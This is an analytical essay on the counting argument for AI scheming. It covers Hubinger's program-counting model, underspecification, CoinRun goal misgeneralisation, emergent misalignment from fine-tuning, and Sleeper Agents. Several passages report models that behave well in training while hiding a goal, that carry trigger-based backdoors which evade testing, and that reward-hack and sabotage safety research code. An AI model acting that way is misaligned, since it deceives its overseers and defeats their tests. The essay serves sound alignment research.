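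Carlsmith objects that some goals straightforwardly explain behaviour. Someone might buy a plane ticket to New York because she wants to be there and has worked out that the flight will take her. If AI systems come to plan like this, he says, they will have goals in a fairly full sense. Another commenter similarly argues that describing a chess program as "trying to win" predicts its moves in positions nobody has seen, while a list of its past moves does not.

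Belrose and Pope later explained that anyone who rejects the principle of indifference outright can ignore the section on goals, which is there to rule out the most plausible way of keeping the principle. The section probably succeeds, since the count depends on goal slots, which are a guess about how networks work. But the underlying worry can be stated purely in terms of behaviour, because many patterns of behaviour agree in training and differ elsewhere. Belrose and Pope themselves say it is an open question which of the patterns in the training data will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

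### Hubinger's count over programs

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected to the parody itself. He argued in the comments that Belrose and Pope should have counted algorithms, meaning the programs that a network's weights might implement, rather than functions. He says that counting algorithms predicts that networks generalise, and that it can still be used to argue for scheming.

He gives the example of data points that lie on a straight line. Many programs compute that line, because a short program is enough and the remaining bits can take any value. Together, these programs outnumber those that memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. Memorisation seems far more common if all the programs that compute the line are mistakenly counted as one.

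The formal version uses the short-program measure, which gives a program of ℓ bits a probability of 2^(−ℓ). Hubinger assumes indifference only about the individual bits of a program, so each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The argument about scheming then continues, in simplified form, as follows.

1. Divide a capable system's program into a model of the world, a procedure that searches for good plans, and a goal. Say that the first two parts take s bits, whether or not the system schemes.
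2. A system whose goal is exactly what its developers intended needs a further a bits to specify that goal. Its probability is 2^(−s−a).
3. A schemer needs some long-term goal g, of length K(g). Any such goal will do, because a system that understands its situation can work out that it should behave well for now. The probability of getting a schemer of some kind is 2^(−s) · Σ 2^(−K(g)), summed over all these goals.
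4. The shared factor 2^(−s) cancels, which leaves a comparison between 2^(−a) and the sum.

Hubinger normally argues that the simplest scheming goal is shorter than the intended one. Here he grants the opposite, so any advantage for schemers has to come from their number. Suppose the intended goal takes 100 bits and every scheming goal takes 120. Each scheming goal is then about a million times less probable than the intended one, but a little over a million of them have the same combined probability as the intended goal. There are 2¹²⁰ strings of 120 bits, so this requires only one string in 2¹⁰⁰ to encode a scheming goal.

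The conclusion is sensitive to the second step. One commenter objected that this step allows only one goal that gets high reward without scheming, when there could be many. A system might care about something that tracks reward almost perfectly, or only about the current episode, and might be safe enough in practice without exactly the intended goal. Hubinger agreed that he had assumed a single such goal. He said more realistic assumptions quickly make the model hard to write down, and he mainly wanted to show that a counting argument can be sound and still predict ordinary generalisation.

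The parody refutes a uniform count over functions, but Hubinger doesn't use one. Belrose replied that a measure that favours short programs exponentially is no longer indifferent, and that she saw no reason to expect results about Turing machines to hold for neural networks. Both accepted that the relevant measure is over a network's parameters. Hubinger thought nobody understood that measure well enough to do the count. Belrose would use the actual distribution of initial weights, and wouldn't call the result a counting argument.

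Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, finds discussions of this kind "often problematically vague", both about what simplicity means and about how training selects for it. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm that the weights implement. The alternative, parameter simplicity, is measured by how much of the network an algorithm uses up. The two measures could rank algorithms differently, since an algorithm with short code might be awkward to build from layers of neurons. The experiments on parameter volume also measured only small networks, none of which had anything like a long-term goal.

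### What does counting add to simplicity?

Steven Byrnes, another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, regards counting and simplicity as two views of the same argument. Goals such as "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus" far outnumber "the goal is helpfulness". It also takes a shorter specification to say "the goal is" and leave the rest to whatever happens to be in memory than to say "the goal is helpfulness". There are so many possible goals because the unspecified bits can be anything.

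In terms of Hubinger's model, suppose the goal slot contains random bits, and that a share r of the possible contents amounts to some goal worth scheming for. The odds of a schemer against a system with the intended goal are then

r · 2ᵃ to 1,

where a is again the number of bits needed to specify the intended goal. If r is 1% and a is 100, the odds are about 10²⁸ to 1. But a system that has learned a good model of the world, with people and their wishes in it, may need only a short pointer to the relevant part. With a pointer of five bits the odds are 0.32 to 1, and the intended goal is the likelier one. So nearly everything depends on how accessible the intended goal is to a network that already knows a great deal, and counting can't tell us that.

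A different commenter asked what counting adds once hypotheses have weights. Counting works for lottery tickets because every ticket has the same chance. But if a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, we can be confident that its chance of heads is close to 0.6, even though almost all guesses about that chance are wrong. The number of possibilities is not enough to go on when some are much more probable than others. The defender replied that one can count and weigh at once, by multiplying the number of possibilities by their probabilities, and that on any reasonable account of what networks tend to learn, the unwanted ways to generalise that fit the training data and have high weight still vastly outweigh the wanted ones.

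The critic asked why, if that is so, deep learning works for image recognition and speech. Language models even follow instructions in languages that did not appear in their instruction training. I think this is the right question, because the defender made an empirical claim about the weights but gave no measurement of them. The critic's examples show that the existence of many ways to perform well in training is not enough to establish that the weights are unfavourable, though the examples don't show that the weights are favourable for every kind of goal.

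Byrnes has a partial answer. He says that every goal a capable schemer might have is compatible with everything in training, because the best way to achieve any of them is to give the right answers for now. Image classifiers don't do this, so their success is little evidence about systems that could. Byrnes assumes the system can already plan and deceive. A measure that favours short programs would penalise these abilities for their complexity, but he assumes training has already produced them despite that penalty. He accepts that counting arguments give negligible evidence if scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

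The short-program measure also ignores how long a program runs, whereas a network has a limited number of layers to compute each output. Byrnes grants that deception takes more computation than honesty, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and the cover story, and he counts this as possibly very weak evidence against scheming. Belrose and Pope add that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning. However, a language model can reason in writing over many steps, so the network's depth doesn't limit the length of its reasoning. Belrose and Pope also say that deep networks favour functions whose output changes slowly with the input, while a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly at a subtle cue. This is less general than they suggest, since Teney and colleagues found that the multiplications in attention layers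 push untrained networks towards complex functions.

### Rules that never disagree in training

There is a simple reason why success on familiar kinds of input is weak evidence about scheming. Take a wanted rule that makes no errors and an unwanted rule that mislabels a share e of inputs from the training distribution. Let their weights before training be w and u. If training works like guess and check, then after n independent examples the odds of the unwanted rule against the wanted one are, on average,

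(u/w) · (1 − e)ⁿ to 1.

With an error rate of 5%, 1,000 examples shrink the odds by a factor of about 2 × 10²², which can overcome very unfavourable starting odds. Training data eliminates bad settings in the same way in the bound of Martinetz and Martinetz. But if the two rules agree on every input that training can produce, e is zero, and the odds stay at u/w however much data there is. More data therefore usually reduces the odds of an overfitting network but not those of a successful schemer, which agrees with the intended rule on all of those inputs. Belrose and Pope's parody treats the two alike because both fit the training set.

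Selecting methods by test accuracy doesn't help either. Test examples usually come from the same distribution as the training examples, so both rules get the same score.

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this problem underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but differ in ways that matter later. They illustrate this with a standard epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate equal to the infection rate minus the recovery rate, so early data determine the difference between the two rates but not their separate values. Suppose cases grow by 0.1 per infected person per day. An infection rate of 0.2 with a recovery rate of 0.1 fits this, and so does 0.6 with 0.5.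 At the peak, about 15% of the population is infected with the first pair of rates and about 1.5% with the second.

They found the same thing in trained networks. They trained 50 copies of an image network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights, among other things. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied more than ten times as much on pixelated versions. They saw a similar pattern in networks that look for eye disease, when the images came from a type of camera absent from the training data. So networks that score about the same on the usual test can still differ on other kinds of images. However, the image networks stayed far above chance even on the pixelated photographs, so they did not fail nearly as badly as a uniform count predicts.

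Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues as evidence that performance carries over to rather different test sets. A commenter noted that the plot they cite compares accuracy on an ordinary test set with accuracy on a shifted one, and leaves out training accuracy. Across models of very different quality, the better model on one test set is usually the better model on the other. D'Amour and colleagues looked at models of the same quality, so this relationship can't explain any differences between them on shifted data. Both findings can be true, and both concern accuracy on a fixed task, which may carry over more easily than a goal.

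### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues ran experiments that relate more closely to goals. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent that learned to go right instead of collecting the coin was playing CoinRun, a game in which it runs and jumps past obstacles. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often used those skills to pursue the wrong goal, running past the coin on its way to the right-hand end.

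Similar behaviour appeared in other games. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were more chests than keys, so picking up every key led to more reward. When keys were plentiful, the agent kept collecting more than it could use.

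Good training performance therefore did not ensure the intended behaviour, which supports those who worry. But the agents learned to "go right", which is short, easy to learn and perfectly reliable in the training levels. This is nothing like a random draw from the behaviours that fit, since under a uniform count we would expect agents to do something arbitrary as soon as anything changed.

Altering a couple of per cent of the training levels was also enough to correct the agent most of the time. The person who brought up the experiment in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay stressed that this needn't have worked. The agent could have learned to go right except in levels resembling the altered ones. There are astronomically many rules of this kind, but they are more complicated than "get the coin", and the agent didn't learn them.

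The formula for the odds roughly explains why so few altered levels suffice. If "go right" fails in 2% of levels, training on 1,000 levels reduces its odds by a factor of about 600 million. The real factor is smaller, because reinforcement learning isn't guess and check and an agent that goes right will sometimes bump into the coin by luck. Unaltered levels don't reduce the odds, however many there are, because "go right" succeeds in all of them.

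The researchers could supply that data because they knew what to vary. A schemer would be harder to correct this way, because if it can tell a test from the real opportunity it is waiting for, it will behave well in the altered levels too, and e will stay at zero. But nobody has shown that training would produce a schemer merely because a schemer could have many different goals. CoinRun is much better evidence for the milder worry that systems learn convenient substitutes for what we want than for the strict counting argument.

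### Teaching a model one bad habit

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can fine-tune them (train a finished model further on a small, specialised data set) and then ask about something unrelated. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer 6,000 coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. They then asked it open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the researchers classed about 20% of its answers as misaligned, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

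Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, and models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class mostly did not either. The code for the security class was also insecure, so what spread to other subjects must have depended on the apparent intention behind the code. In another experiment, the model wrote insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request. It then gave misaligned answers almost only when the trigger was present, so a test without the trigger would have found very little wrong.

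This result is awkward for anyone who thinks that networks reliably generalise as people want, because the fine-tuning data specified nothing about ruling the world and few people would have guessed what the model would say. It is at least as awkward for a uniform count, which implies that behaviour on unrelated questions should have no connection to the code. The model instead extended its training in a direction that makes sense in hindsight. Belrose and Pope could also point out that the data showed bad behaviour, so the model learned a broader version of what it was given. Bad behaviour after training on good data would be stronger evidence of scheming.

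*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), by Anna Soligo and colleagues, reports that ordinary fine-tuning on data such as bad medical advice made models behave badly in general, although nobody had asked for that. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, the researchers had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. This narrow solution fitted the training data less well than the general one and was less robust when they disturbed the weights. That looks like the parameter volumes of small networks on a larger scale, since a solution that survives disturbance has many nearby weight settings that do the same thing.

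The same kind of spread happens when the training data contains nothing malicious. Betley and colleagues reported later in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to use outdated names for birds answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and mentioned the telegraph as a recent invention. "Use old names for birds" and "it is the nineteenth century" fit the bird data equally well, though a person would probably have chosen the first.

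Unwanted generalisation of this sort can be easy to reverse once someone knows about it. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored a misaligned model to good behaviour. A modest amount of data also fixed the problem with the coin.

Researchers at Anthropic studied a more realistic source of bad behaviour in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real company tasks where such cheating was possible. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere. It tried to sabotage a safety research project in 12% of trials when asked to work on the project's code. Standard safety training on chat-style requests made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still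 misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations would have missed this.

One remedy in that study was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but the spread to other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. As with the security class, training on almost the same actions led to very different behaviour elsewhere when the apparent meaning of those actions changed. An enormous number of behaviours were compatible with cheating on programming tasks in both cases, so the count can't explain the difference.

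In his exchange with critics, Hubinger also cited *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which he and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Safety training failed to remove this behaviour from the larger models, and the models' written reasoning remained deceptive. Hubinger took this as strong evidence against the idea that further training will naturally get rid of deceptive reasoning. A critic replied that the researchers had put the behaviour in deliberately, and that reasoning which grew out of a model's own goals might respond differently to training. The experiment shows that good behaviour in ordinary tests can coexist with a hidden exception, but it provides no evidence about how often training would produce such an exception without anyone intending it, which is what the counting argument claims to predict.
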